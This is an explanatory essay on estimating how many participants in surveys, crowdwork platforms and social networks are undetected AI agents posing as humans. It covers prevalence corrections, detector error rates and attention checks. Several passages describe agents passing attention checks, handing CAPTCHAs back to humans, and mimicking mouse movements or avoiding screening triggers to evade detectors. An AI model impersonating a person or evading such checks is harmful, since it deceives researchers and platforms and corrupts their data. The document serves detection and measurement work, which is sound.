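# Estimating how many participants in an online population are undetected AI agents

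## What counts as an undetected AI agent, and out of what total?

An undetected AI agent is software, driven by a language model, that takes part in an online population as though it were a person and that nobody has identified as software. The population may be the panel behind an opinion poll, the workers on a site that pays for small tasks, the reviewers of a product or the accounts on a social network. All of these rest on the assumption that a person is behind each participant, and that assumption has become easier to break. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes how browser tools such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent or the open-source Browser-Use can read a study, click through the consent form and fill in the questionnaire with little or no human help once someone has started them.

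*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) lists 30 agents in public use, of which 21 have no documented default for disclosing that they are AI. Only seven publish stable identifying strings and network addresses that a website could check. Only ChatGPT Agent signs each of its requests cryptographically, so a site that checks for the signature can recognise it. Because researchers can't count agents by their labels, they have to estimate prevalence, which is the share of a stated population that has a stated property at a stated time. Prevalence includes agents that a detector has already caught, so these must be subtracted to find the undetected share.

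### Four kinds of participant

News stories and a fair amount of research put four quite different participants under the word "bot".

An autonomous agent is a system driven by a language model that reads, clicks, answers or posts without a person directing each step. A scripted bot is an older type of program that follows fixed rules or answers at random, without a language model. An AI-assisted participant is a real person who uses a chatbot for some or all answers, perhaps innocently, to translate a question or tidy a sentence. Dishonest humans do everything by hand but don't try to answer truthfully, usually because they want the reward. Some of them work in click farms, which are organised groups that produce answers, reviews or clicks in bulk for money. Survey researchers use the wider term bogus respondent for anyone, human or machine, who answers without trying to be truthful.

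Mistaking careless or incomplete human responses for bots can ruin an estimate. In 2022 the psychologists Webb and Tangney reported that fewer than 3 percent of the responses they had collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, came from humans, and they blamed bots for the rest. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Justin Sulik, a psychologist in Munich, objected that they had counted people who never finished the questionnaire and had treated a failed attention check (a question that tests whether the respondent is reading) as proof of a bot, even though people often fail such checks.

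Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, investigated the source of the bad data. They showed respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as the eggplant, or brinjal, and 96 percent of the problematic respondents gave the Indian name. They invited respondents who looked like bots to video interviews, and people turned up. They also found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker accounts for sale. One member of the team co-founded CloudResearch, a company that sells vetted survey samples, but that conflict of interest would not easily explain these findings. The studies ran from 2018 to 2023, mostly before language-model agents could fill in a survey, so they are weak evidence about who is answering in 2026.

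Newer work still merges these categories. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review from a large American survey organisation, claims that automated programs make up nearly half of internet traffic. It then cites fraud rates of 15 to 30 percent across market research and single surveys in which over 90 percent of responses were bad. The traffic figure is not a share of respondents, as the others are, and humans, scripts or agents may have committed the fraud. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported on an audit of survey companies, and its headline could describe either a person pasting from a chatbot or an agent working alone.

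Agents also need to be divided into two kinds. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent that completes a survey because a human gave it the link from one that operates inside a managed panel, where it must maintain an account history and pass identity and device checks survey after survey. They consider the second kind far harder to run and argue that nobody has demonstrated it. They have an interest in the answer, since one of them works for Prolific, a leading recruitment platform, and another used to advise it, but the distinction is still sound. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction more generally, noting that agents' ability to pass a survey's checks does not prove that anyone has deployed them in large numbers.

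### Cases on the border

If a woman opens a paid survey, starts an agent and watches while it answers, her submission counts as an agent's because no person takes part in answering. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement, and ranks it by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The woman in this example is an observer. If she had typed her own opinions and asked the software to improve the wording, she would be an AI-assisted participant.

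Cases where a person and an AI share the work are harder to classify. Rilla and colleagues point out that agents can hand control back to a human when they meet an obstacle such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, and then carry on. NORC describes fraudsters who answer a survey's screening questions by hand and let a bot finish it. A workable rule of thumb is to ask whether the person or the machine chose the answers that the researcher will analyse. By that rule, both submissions belong mostly to the machine, although an entry check would have found a person. But Rilla and colleagues are probably right that assistance and full delegation lie on a continuum with "no clear cutoffs".

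An account that a person runs by day and a program runs by night is hard to classify. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) calls such accounts cyborgs. Many bot detectors treat any partly automated account as a bot. If an evaluator labels cyborgs as human because a human can reply to messages, the detector appears to produce many false positives, even though those accounts are bots under its definition. The paper recommends a continuous score for the degree of automation instead of a bot-or-human label. Another option is to count a smaller unit, such as posts. If the account's owner writes 30 posts by day and an agent writes 30 by night, there is no good way to decide whether the account is an agent, but half of its posts are an agent's.

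Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, had the same problem in reverse, because its impostors were people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to tell them from agents. Agents on the site woke on a regular cycle of four hours or more, so Li took evenly spaced posts as a sign of autonomy and erratic ones as a sign of human prompting. By that measure, 15.3 percent of the accounts with enough posts to judge were autonomous, 54.8 percent were under human influence, and 29.9 percent fell in between. Li chose the cut-off points, and different ones would reclassify many accounts.

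### Detecting one agent and estimating a share

Computer scientists distinguish classification, which here means deciding whether a particular participant is an agent, from quantification, which means estimating what share of participants are agents. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), the outline of a research competition on quantification, treats it as well known that classifying every item and counting the results usually gives a poor estimate of the share.

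The share of participants a detector flags can differ from the prevalence, which is the share who are agents, even when the detector is accurate. A detector's sensitivity is the probability that it flags an agent. Its specificity is the probability that it leaves a human unflagged, and one minus the specificity is the false positive rate. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives an example with solar panels, in which 100 of 1,000 rooftops have them. A program with 98 percent sensitivity and 97 percent specificity flags 98 of the roofs with panels and 27 of the 900 without, or 125 in total. The flagged share is therefore 12.5 percent, while the prevalence is 10 percent.

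A much weaker detector can also give an accurate count. Suppose it misses 20 of 100 agents and wrongly flags 20 of 900 humans. It flags exactly 100 participants, so the estimated share is correct even though one in five of those flagged is human. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) makes the general point that mistakes in opposite directions can cancel, so an accurate count does not require an accurate classifier. Whether they cancel depends on the share of agents in the population. With 10 agents and 990 humans, the same detector would flag 8 agents and 22 humans, three times the true number of agents. A researcher who knows the detector's two error rates can correct the flagged share in either population without finding out which flagged participants were human.

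Some methods estimate the AI share of a collection without judging each item in it. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) applied one to peer reviews of scientific papers. After the release of ChatGPT, the word "commendable" became almost ten times as likely to appear in a sentence of the reviews for one AI conference. This doesn't prove that any one review was machine-written, since people use the word too. But across thousands of reviews, the method can find the mix of human and machine writing that matches the frequencies of many such words, and the machine share of that mix is the estimate. In tests on collections with known proportions, the method's error was 3.4 times smaller than that of existing detectors on familiar kinds of text and 4.6 times smaller on unfamiliar ones.

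Each of these approaches requires ground truth, meaning knowledge, independent of the detector under test, of who is an agent. Someone must have measured the error rates on known agents and known humans, or collected writing whose origin is certain. Ground truth is scarce for hidden participants. Cresci and colleagues observe that researchers don't know how many accounts belong to the bot networks they have found or how many networks they have missed, so no collection of known bots can be a fair sample of all bots.

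### The unit and the total

Even if we knew exactly which participants were agents, we would still have to choose what to count. For example, a review site might have 1,000 accounts. 990 of them belong to 990 different people, who each post 10 reviews a month. The other 10 are agents, all started by one other person, and each posts 990 reviews a month. Humans load 5 pages per review, and agents load 20.

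| What one counts | Total | Due to agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 991 | 1 (the operator) | 0.1% |
| Accounts | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Submissions | 19,800 | 9,900 | 50% |
| Page requests | 247,500 | 198,000 | 80% |

All four figures are correct, so a reporter could use them to claim either that AI has taken over the site or that it is barely present.

In real data, the share of workers who have ever used AI can be much larger than the share of submissions that involve it. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly, and matched them to the workers' records on the platform. Some 68 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1 percent of their 712,930 submissions involved it, and 21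 workers accounted for 64 percent of those. Part of the gap arises because the 68 percent includes anyone who used ChatGPT on even one study in a period of more than three years. These were AI-assisted people rather than agents, but the same distinction between counting workers and counting submissions applies to agents.

Moltbook is a more extreme case. It advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz got into the site's unprotected database and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 agents each. Li found that just four accounts had written 32 percent of all the comments.

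### The dispute over Twitter's 5 percent

In 2022, Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter, then tried to withdraw, saying the company had understated its bots. Twitter put them at 5 percent, while academic work had suggested 9 to 15 percent. Varol (2022) argued in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* that much of the disagreement was about what each side was counting.

The definitions differed. Botometer, a detection tool that Varol helped develop, classifies an account as a bot if software controls it at least in part, so a newspaper's automatic headline feed counts. Twitter was looking for false and spam accounts, and it gave developers tools to build harmless automated ones. BotSentinel, a third system, classifies accounts by intent to deceive, so a person with a fake persona can count.

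The populations also differed. Twitter's 5 percent was a share of its "monetizable daily active usage", the 237.8 million accounts that logged in on an average day, including those of people who only read. The 9 to 15 percent came from Varol's 2017 study, which covered English-language accounts with more than 200 tweets in total and more than 90 in the previous three months. Such a threshold excludes people who only read, which tends to raise the share of bots. If 10 of 100 accounts that post are bots, and another 100 humans log in only to read, bots make up 10 percent of posters but 5 percent of users.

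Varol then used a public archive of tweets from the summer of 2021 to show how much the estimate depends on which accounts are counted. Among accounts that still existed a year later, 8.6 percent looked like bots. But 11.3 percent of the accounts had disappeared by then, and Twitter had presumably removed some of them for being bots. When Varol scored every account on its profile at the time of the tweet, the share rose to about 16.5 percent. If he assumed that all the deleted accounts were bots, it was about 20 percent.

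This is good evidence for his thesis, because the figure doubled even though the detector stayed the same. But it doesn't show that the dispute was only about definitions. Any systematic error in the detector would affect all three of his figures, and Varol, who concludes that his 2017 range remains reasonable, is not a neutral judge of it. Twitter also held login records and network addresses that no outsider could see. Agreeing on a definition would have made the two sides' numbers comparable, but it would not have shown which was right.

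### Who needs the figure

The right unit depends on who will use the estimate. Survey researchers want the share of completed questionnaires, because they average over questionnaires, and they need it separately for each kind of participant. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which AI assistance on 10 percent of responses shrank an experimental effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and another in which 4.4 percent inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. The bias can go in either direction, so researchers cannot assume that contamination weakens findings. A recruitment platform that wants to expel offenders would find the share of accounts more useful. Investors in a social network care about people who can see an advertisement, which is why Twitter reported on daily users.

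Developers of language models also have a stake, because contaminated answers may eventually enter the training data of later models, as Lin (2026) warns in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*. For developers, the volume of contaminated text matters much more than the number of accounts that produced it.

Some researchers and officials want to know how many agents are operating across the world, or how many people operate them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* lists which products exist and reports how few of them identify themselves, but not how many copies are running or for whom. Researchers and officials can usually get only the share of one panel's submissions or one website's traffic that comes from agents. To turn that share into a count, they would also need to know how much each agent does and how many panels or sites it visits.

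## How does a number of flagged participants become an estimate of prevalence?

Everyone whom a detector flags is either an agent it caught or a human it mistook for one. Write p for the flagged share, prev for the prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Caught agents then make up Se × prev of the sample, and mistaken humans make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − prev), so

p = Se × prev + (1 − Sp) × (1 − prev)

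Collecting the terms that contain prev gives p = (Se + Sp − 1) × prev + (1 − Sp), which rearranges to

prev = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The estimated prevalence is the flagged share minus the false positive rate, divided by the difference between the detector's chance of flagging an agent and its chance of flagging a human. In the solar panel example, where a program flagged 12.5 percent of roofs, the formula gives (0.125 − 0.03) / 0.95 = 0.10, the true prevalence.

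Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Computer scientists call it adjusted count, the name Forman gave the same equation, written with counts instead of shares, in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (2005). Forman wanted to track quantities such as the monthly number of news articles about terrorism. The method predates both names, and *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) traces its use to at least 1966.

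Suppose a detector flags 30 of 1,000 survey participants. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the estimated prevalence is 0.01 / 0.78, or 1.3 percent. The table shows how this estimate changes with other error rates.

| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.60 | Sensitivity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.98 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 3.4% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
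| 1.00 | 5.0% | 3.8% | 3.2% |

At a specificity of 0.97, a sample of 1,000 humans would produce 30 flags without any agents. Lowering specificity by one percentage point to 0.97 therefore reduces the estimate from 1.3 percent to zero, while raising it by one point increases the estimate to 2.5 percent. A change of 35 points in sensitivity affects the estimate less.

### Why false positives dominate when agents are rare

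Specificity matters so much because almost everyone in the sample is human. *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research* describes a detector made of visual puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI models. It flagged 97.1 percent of 526 agents deployed by researchers and 4.1 percent of 1,007 human participants. In a survey of 1,000 participants, 10 of them agents, it would flag about 10 agents and 41 humans, so four in five of those flagged would be human. If the survey had no agents, it would still flag about 41 people.

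The flagged share can be higher or lower than the prevalence. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the prevalence at which the bias changes direction. They study language models that grade other models' answers, but the algebra is the same. The flagged share is too high when the prevalence is below (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), and too low when it is above. For the visual puzzles this threshold is 59 percent, so the flagged share would be too high in any realistic survey.

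The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, also determines how much the correction magnifies errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies it as Youden's J, a standard summary of a test's quality, and warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. In *Authenticity checks*, Gordon (2026) reports that Prolific tried seven detection methods on 125 humans and 125 runs of AI agents. Mouse tracking had a sensitivity of 94 percent and a specificity of 96 percent, so J was 0.90. Ordinary attention checks had a sensitivity of 32 percent and a specificity of 86 percent, so J was only 0.18. If chance raises the flagged share by one percentage point, the estimate rises by 1.1 points with mouse tracking and by 5.6 points with attention checks.

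### Error rates from another sample

Researchers usually measure a detector's error rates on a validation sample, then use those rates to correct the number of participants flagged in a survey. The two groups can contain different shares of agents. The correction requires only that agents are as likely to be flagged in the survey as in the validation sample, and that the same is true of humans.

Some popular alternatives also need the validation sample to have about the same share of agents as the study. The basic form of prediction-powered inference, for example, takes the difference between the true share of agents in the validation sample and the share the detector flags there, then adds it to the flagged share in the study. Suppose the validation sample is half human and half agent, like Gordon's, and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The detector would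 flag 41 percent of that sample when 50 percent are agents, a difference of 9 points. Adding 9 points to a flagged share of 3 percent in the study gives 12 percent, but the correct answer is 1.3 percent. Lee and colleagues found this kind of bias in simulations, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed close to the true value.

But error rates can also differ between samples, and the correction can then give a badly wrong estimate. Gordon's test included three visual tasks of the same general kind as the puzzles above, and 29 percent of the humans failed at least one of them. If a researcher used these tasks on a sample with no agents, but assumed the published rates of 97.1 percent of agents and 4.1 percent of humans flagged, the estimated prevalence would be (0.29 − 0.041) / 0.93, or 27 percent. The tasks and the rule for failing were probably not identical in the two studies, which is a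 good reason to validate the exact version in use.

The prevalence estimate also depends on who is in the validation sample. Gordon recruited people with the highest approval ratings on Prolific to make sure they were genuine. These people may be more careful than the average participant, in which case the measured specificity is too high for everyone else. Approval ratings are also an imperfect ground truth. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that when the reference contains errors, the data may support only a range of error rates, and therefore a range of prevalences.

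Error rates must also refer to the same unit as the flagged share. Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of agents' submissions and 2 percent of humans', and a platform suspends any account after one flag. If errors are independent across submissions, after ten submissions per account the platform would have suspended nearly every agent, but also 18 percent of humans. Applying the error rates for submissions to the share of accounts suspended would greatly overestimate prevalence.

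### The margin of error

Sampling error enters both through the survey and through the validation study. Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out, has a term for each source. With n survey participants, h known humans and a known agents,

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − prev)²/h + Se(1 − Se)prev²/a] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

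In the example of 30 flags among 1,000 participants, only the survey term would remain if the error rates were known exactly. The standard error would be 0.7 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval would run from about zero to 2.6 percent. If the error rates came from tests on 200 humans and 200 agents, the standard error would double to 1.4 points and the upper end of the interval would rise to 4.1 percent. Uncertainty about specificity would supply 77 percent of the variance. Uncertainty about sensitivity would supply only 0.1 percent, because the formula multiplies the sensitivity term by the square of the prevalence, which is tiny.

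Edwards and colleagues give the example of a study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered this to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured on just 32 people without HIV.

An interval of "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" is unreliable near zero. Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly for this reason, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. One remedy, which Lee and colleagues use, is to add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count before calculating the interval. In their simulations, the adjusted interval contained the true value close to 95 percent of the time, while an interval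 around the uncorrected share almost never did.

Another remedy is simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, after testing it on 164 pairs with known answers. The researchers redrew the sample of papers and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity 10,000 times, applied the correction to each draw, and used the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

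The formula can also produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected the rates at which AI systems recommended items that really were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Forman replaces negative estimates with zero. That is reasonable for a single report, but a researcher who does it in 20 surveys and averages the results will find agents where there are none, because the replacement removes only downward errors. A clearly negative estimate is also a sign that the error rates don't fit the population.

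### What antibody surveys teach

The best-known failure to allow for these uncertainties was in a COVID-19 antibody survey. In April 2020 a team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, and 50 (1.5 percent) tested positive. After adjusting for demographics, the team estimated the prevalence at 2.5 to 4.2 percent, which implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as officials had recorded.

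Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the figures. They first treated every combination of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as equally plausible, then weighted each by how well it predicted three results together: the 50 positives among residents, 2 false positives in 401 samples known to lack antibodies, and 103 detections in 122 samples known to have them. The 95 percent interval for prevalence ran from zero to 1.8 percent.

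Prevalence could have been zero because the validation data did not rule out a false positive rate of 1.5 percent. A test with that rate would make two or fewer errors in 401 samples about 6 percent of the time, and it would produce 50 positives among the residents even if none had been infected. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) found that the probability distribution for the county's prevalence has a second peak at zero, which a formula based on one standard error cannot represent.

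The team later added more validation data from 13 studies of specificity and 3 of sensitivity. When Gelman and Carpenter allowed the error rates to vary between studies, the upper limit for prevalence rose to 16 percent. Three studies are too few to show much about how sensitivity varies, so the model could not exclude a very low sensitivity in Santa Clara. Gelman and Carpenter considered such variation implausible for these tests, and when they assumed less of it, the interval fell to between 0.1 and 2.1 percent.

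That assumption is harder to justify when estimating the prevalence of AI agents. Gordon's test included pairs of questions that should receive consistent answers. The agents' rates of consistency ranged from 27 to 91 percent, so the check's sensitivity ranged from 9 to 73 percent depending on which agent took the survey. A researcher who doesn't know which agents are in use should therefore accept a wide interval, even after testing the detector on hundreds of runs.

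### A detector that makes no errors

According to Gordon, Prolific's own detector correctly classified all 125 humans and all 125 agent runs. Using a specificity of exactly 1 in the formula would still be a mistake, because a detector with a small error rate can easily make no errors in a small sample.

If the true false positive rate is f, the chance that n humans all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. The exact 95 percent upper limit is the value of f at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

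f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 125 humans, this upper limit is 2.4 percent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons to use a shortcut that gives nearly the same answer, taking 3/n as the upper limit whenever n is above 30. To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one human in 1,000, a researcher would need to test it on about 3,000 known humans without an error.

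*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, the largest survey of the question, used a detector that had made no errors in a pilot. It flagged at most 1 percent of participants on every platform except Mechanical Turk. A perfect score on 125 humans doesn't rule out a false positive rate high enough to produce all those flags. The survey results set a tighter limit on that rate than the pilot does, since a rate of 2.4 percent would have produced more flags than were observed. But a rate of 1 percent could still account for every flag outside Mechanical Turk, even if no agents were present.

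For sensitivity, the same formula gives a lower limit of 97.6 percent if the 125 runs were independent, but they came from only five agents, with 25 runs each. If a detector either always catches a given agent or always misses it, the effective sample size is five, and the lower limit falls to 55 percent. Even the 55 percent limit assumes that Prolific drew its five agents at random from those in use, but four were commercial products and Prolific built the fifth.

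### When nobody knows the sensitivity

If a detector never flags a human, the correction reduces to prev = p / Se. The flagged share, p, is then a lower bound on prevalence, because every flagged participant is an agent and the detector may have missed others. If it flags 1 percent of participants, prevalence is 1.25 percent at a sensitivity (Se) of 0.8 and 10 percent at a sensitivity of 0.1. Without information about sensitivity, the flagged share gives no useful upper bound.

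A flagged share of zero is even less informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that looked for defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. The model flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Dividing zero by any sensitivity gives zero, so the correction could not account for the missed defects.

Researchers can often defend a range for the sensitivity but not a single value, and that range gives a range for the prevalence. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) developed this approach for early COVID-19 data, using a sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.95. With that range, a flagged share of 1 percent would mean a prevalence between 1.1 and 1.4 percent. If false positives are possible, the lower bound falls. For 3 percent flagged and a false positive rate of up to 2.4 percent,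 the lower bound is (0.03 − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024), or 0.6 percent.

It is better to start from a range for the detector's sensitivity than from a range for the share of unflagged participants who are agents, such as 10 to 40 percent, because a range for the sensitivity doesn't build in a minimum prevalence. Anyone who assumes that at least 10 percent of unflagged participants are agents will find at least 10 percent in every survey, even if the detector flags nobody. Stoye rightly objects to the equivalent assumption in an earlier COVID-19 analysis.

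Stoye's method also covers detectors that check only part of a population. Suppose a platform screens 40 percent of its accounts and flags 1 percent of those, with no false positives and a sensitivity of at least 0.5. The unscreened accounts could all be human or all be agents, so overall prevalence is between 0.4 and 60.8 percent. If screened accounts are at least as likely to be agents as the rest, the upper bound falls to 2 percent. That assumption is plausible for a platform that screens accounts because they look suspicious, but much less plausible if agents have learned to avoid whatever triggers the screening.

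### Several detectors and no ground truth

Latent class models try to estimate prevalence and error rates together, without known agents or known humans. They assume that each participant belongs to one of two hidden classes, and then search for the class sizes and error rates that best reproduce the observed pattern of flags. The probability that two detectors both flag a participant, for example, is

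Se₁ × Se₂ × prev + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − prev)

Two detectors divide participants into four groups: those flagged by both, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. The four shares add up to 1, so only three of them are independent. Three numbers are too few to solve uniquely for the five unknowns, which are the prevalence and each detector's sensitivity and specificity.

The statisticians Hui and Walter solved this problem by applying the same two detectors to two populations. This gives six numbers for six unknowns, because the second population adds only one unknown, its own prevalence. With three detectors, one population is enough, according to the rule that *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* quotes from their work. If the detectors also never flag humans, the method closely resembles estimating the size of a hidden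 population from overlapping lists.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions behind the two-population version. The prevalence must differ between the populations, each detector must have the same error rates in both, and the detectors' errors must be independent within each class. Survey panels probably differ in prevalence. Equal error rates are doubtful, because the quality of human answers varies widely between platforms, and a detector that flags careless people would have a higher false positive rate on platforms with more of them.

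Independence is even harder to defend. It means that when a participant is an agent, the chance that one detector misses it is the same whether or not another does. But an agent that imitates human mouse movements may well fool both a mouse tracker and a risk score that uses the same signals. The two detectors then agree more often than independent ones would, which raises the model's estimates of their accuracy.

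Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same cases, in 504 scenarios with 1,000 data sets each. The standard model tended to overestimate the sensitivity of the correlated tests, by a median of 9 percentage points, and to underestimate the prevalence. The usual checks for correlation identified the correlated pair only 10 to 12 percent of the time, and wrongly identified the other two tests as correlated 50 to 65 percent of the time.

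Humans' errors can also be correlated. A bored participant may fail an attention check, contradict an earlier answer and click through at high speed. A model that receives only these signals will group together participants who trip several detectors, but the calculation doesn't show that they are agents. Without some participants known to be agents or known to be human, the researcher may mistake the share of bored humans for the share of agents.

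### How large a study needs to be

Suppose a researcher expects a prevalence of about 1 percent and wants a margin of error of 0.5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The standard error must then be 0.5 / 1.96, or 0.255 percentage points. Putting this into the variance formula gives the approximate sample sizes below.

| Detector | Survey participants | Known humans | Known agents |
|---|---|---|---|
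| Perfect | 1,500 | none | none |
| Se 0.80, Sp 0.98, both known exactly | 6,800 | none | none |
| Se 0.80, Sp 0.98, both estimated | 12,000 | 12,000 | 200 |
| Se 0.80, Sp 0.999, both estimated | 3,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

Recruiting 12,000 people and confirming that each is human would cost far more than most surveys. Money is much better spent on a detector with fewer false positives than on a larger sample. The last row is slightly optimistic, because a validation sample of 1,000 humans would produce only about one false positive, too few for the variance formula to be reliable.

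The balance between known humans and known agents also matters. Lee and colleagues offer a shortcut for dividing a validation budget between them. In the example with a specificity of 0.98, the shortcut gives 11 humans for every agent, while the full variance formula gives about 35. The shortcut uses the flagged share, 2.8 percent, in place of the prevalence, 1 percent, which works badly when most flags are false.

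Existing validation studies fall well short of these numbers. One of the larger ones tested the visual puzzles on 1,007 humans. At a prevalence of 1 percent, uncertainty about the puzzles' specificity alone would leave a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points, even in a survey of a million participants.

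## What do attention checks and trap questions measure?

Researchers rarely know who is behind a survey response, so they include questions whose right answer they know in advance. According to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, these safeguards were meant to catch people who weren't paying attention or had misunderstood, not an opponent that adapts. A failed check is evidence about attention or honesty, but it is evidence about machines only if machines fail more often than people do.

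### Four kinds of check

An instructed-answer question tells the respondent which option to choose, such as "somewhat like me" on one line of a personality questionnaire. A scripted bot that picks at random among five options fails four times in five, and so does a person who clicks without looking. A language model reads every line, so it has little trouble passing.

An impossible-claim question asks whether the respondent has done something that nobody, or almost nobody, has done. Scripts that answer at random fail this check, and so do people who say yes to everything because a yes often gets them into a paid survey.

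A consistency pair asks for the same fact twice, such as age near the start and year of birth near the end. The answers may not match if someone is inventing the respondent and forgets the details. Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025), in *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, sent Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI, through a survey 100 times. Its two ages matched in all 71 runs where they gave it a demographic profile, but in only 28 percent of the 29 runs where they didn't. Operator also passed every attention check, including one asking how often it had ridden a dinosaur to work.

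Open-text questions have respondents answer in their own words. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* says that asking participants to justify their answers in writing was best practice until recently, because researchers expected bots to handle multiple choice but not prose. That expectation was reasonable before language models.

### One sample, three flagged shares

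Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tried three screening methods on the same 11,114 American adults, who took an opt-in survey (one that people sign up for themselves) in November 2024. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports the results.

The first method was a set of four trap questions. Six percent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up. Nine percent said they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which ceased to exist in 1920. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8 percent said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, a type of ship of which only two were built. Pew classed the 1,963 people (18 percent) who made at least one of these claims as bogus respondents.

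If the four errors had been unrelated, about 29 percent of respondents would have made at least one. The actual figure was lower, which means the same people tended to make several of the errors. This pattern fits habitual yes-saying or random answering much better than honest people occasionally clicking the wrong box.

The second method was Sentry, a commercial screening system from CloudResearch that asks a few questions before the survey and inspects the respondent's device, location and browser. Sentry normally turns away anyone who fails, but for this study it let everyone through. It flagged 5,369 people, or 48 percent. Of those, 70 percent gave a problematic written answer and 47 percent showed yes-saying, while only 7 percent failed a check for fraudulent behaviour.

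Sentry's total depends heavily on its rule of flagging anyone who fails a single check. Only 1,879 people failed more than one, so a rule that required two failures would have flagged 17 percent of the sample, about the same share as the trap questions did. The total also depends on the standard for written answers. About a third of all respondents gave a problematic written answer in Sentry, but only 12 percent did so on Pew's own open question later in the survey.

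Third, Pew looked for each respondent in a commercial voter file, a database of nearly all registered American voters. It could not match 7,137 people, or 64 percent. About four in five of them had declined to give their name and address.

Mercer states that there is no direct way to know what proportion of bogus respondents each method caught, or how many valid ones it flagged by mistake. Without those rates, nobody can correct for errors in the share of respondents that each of the three methods flagged. Mercer instead compared data quality before and after each screen. One measure was the share of people who said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions. Another was the order effect, which is how much more often respondents chose an answer when it came first. On one question, 43 percent said that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when that option came first,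 compared with 34 percent when it came second.

| Screen | Flagged | Yes to 10 or more questions, among those left | Average order effect, among those left | Problematic written answers, among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 7% | 7 points | 12% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points | 7% |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 4 points | 5% |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | 9 points | about 12% |

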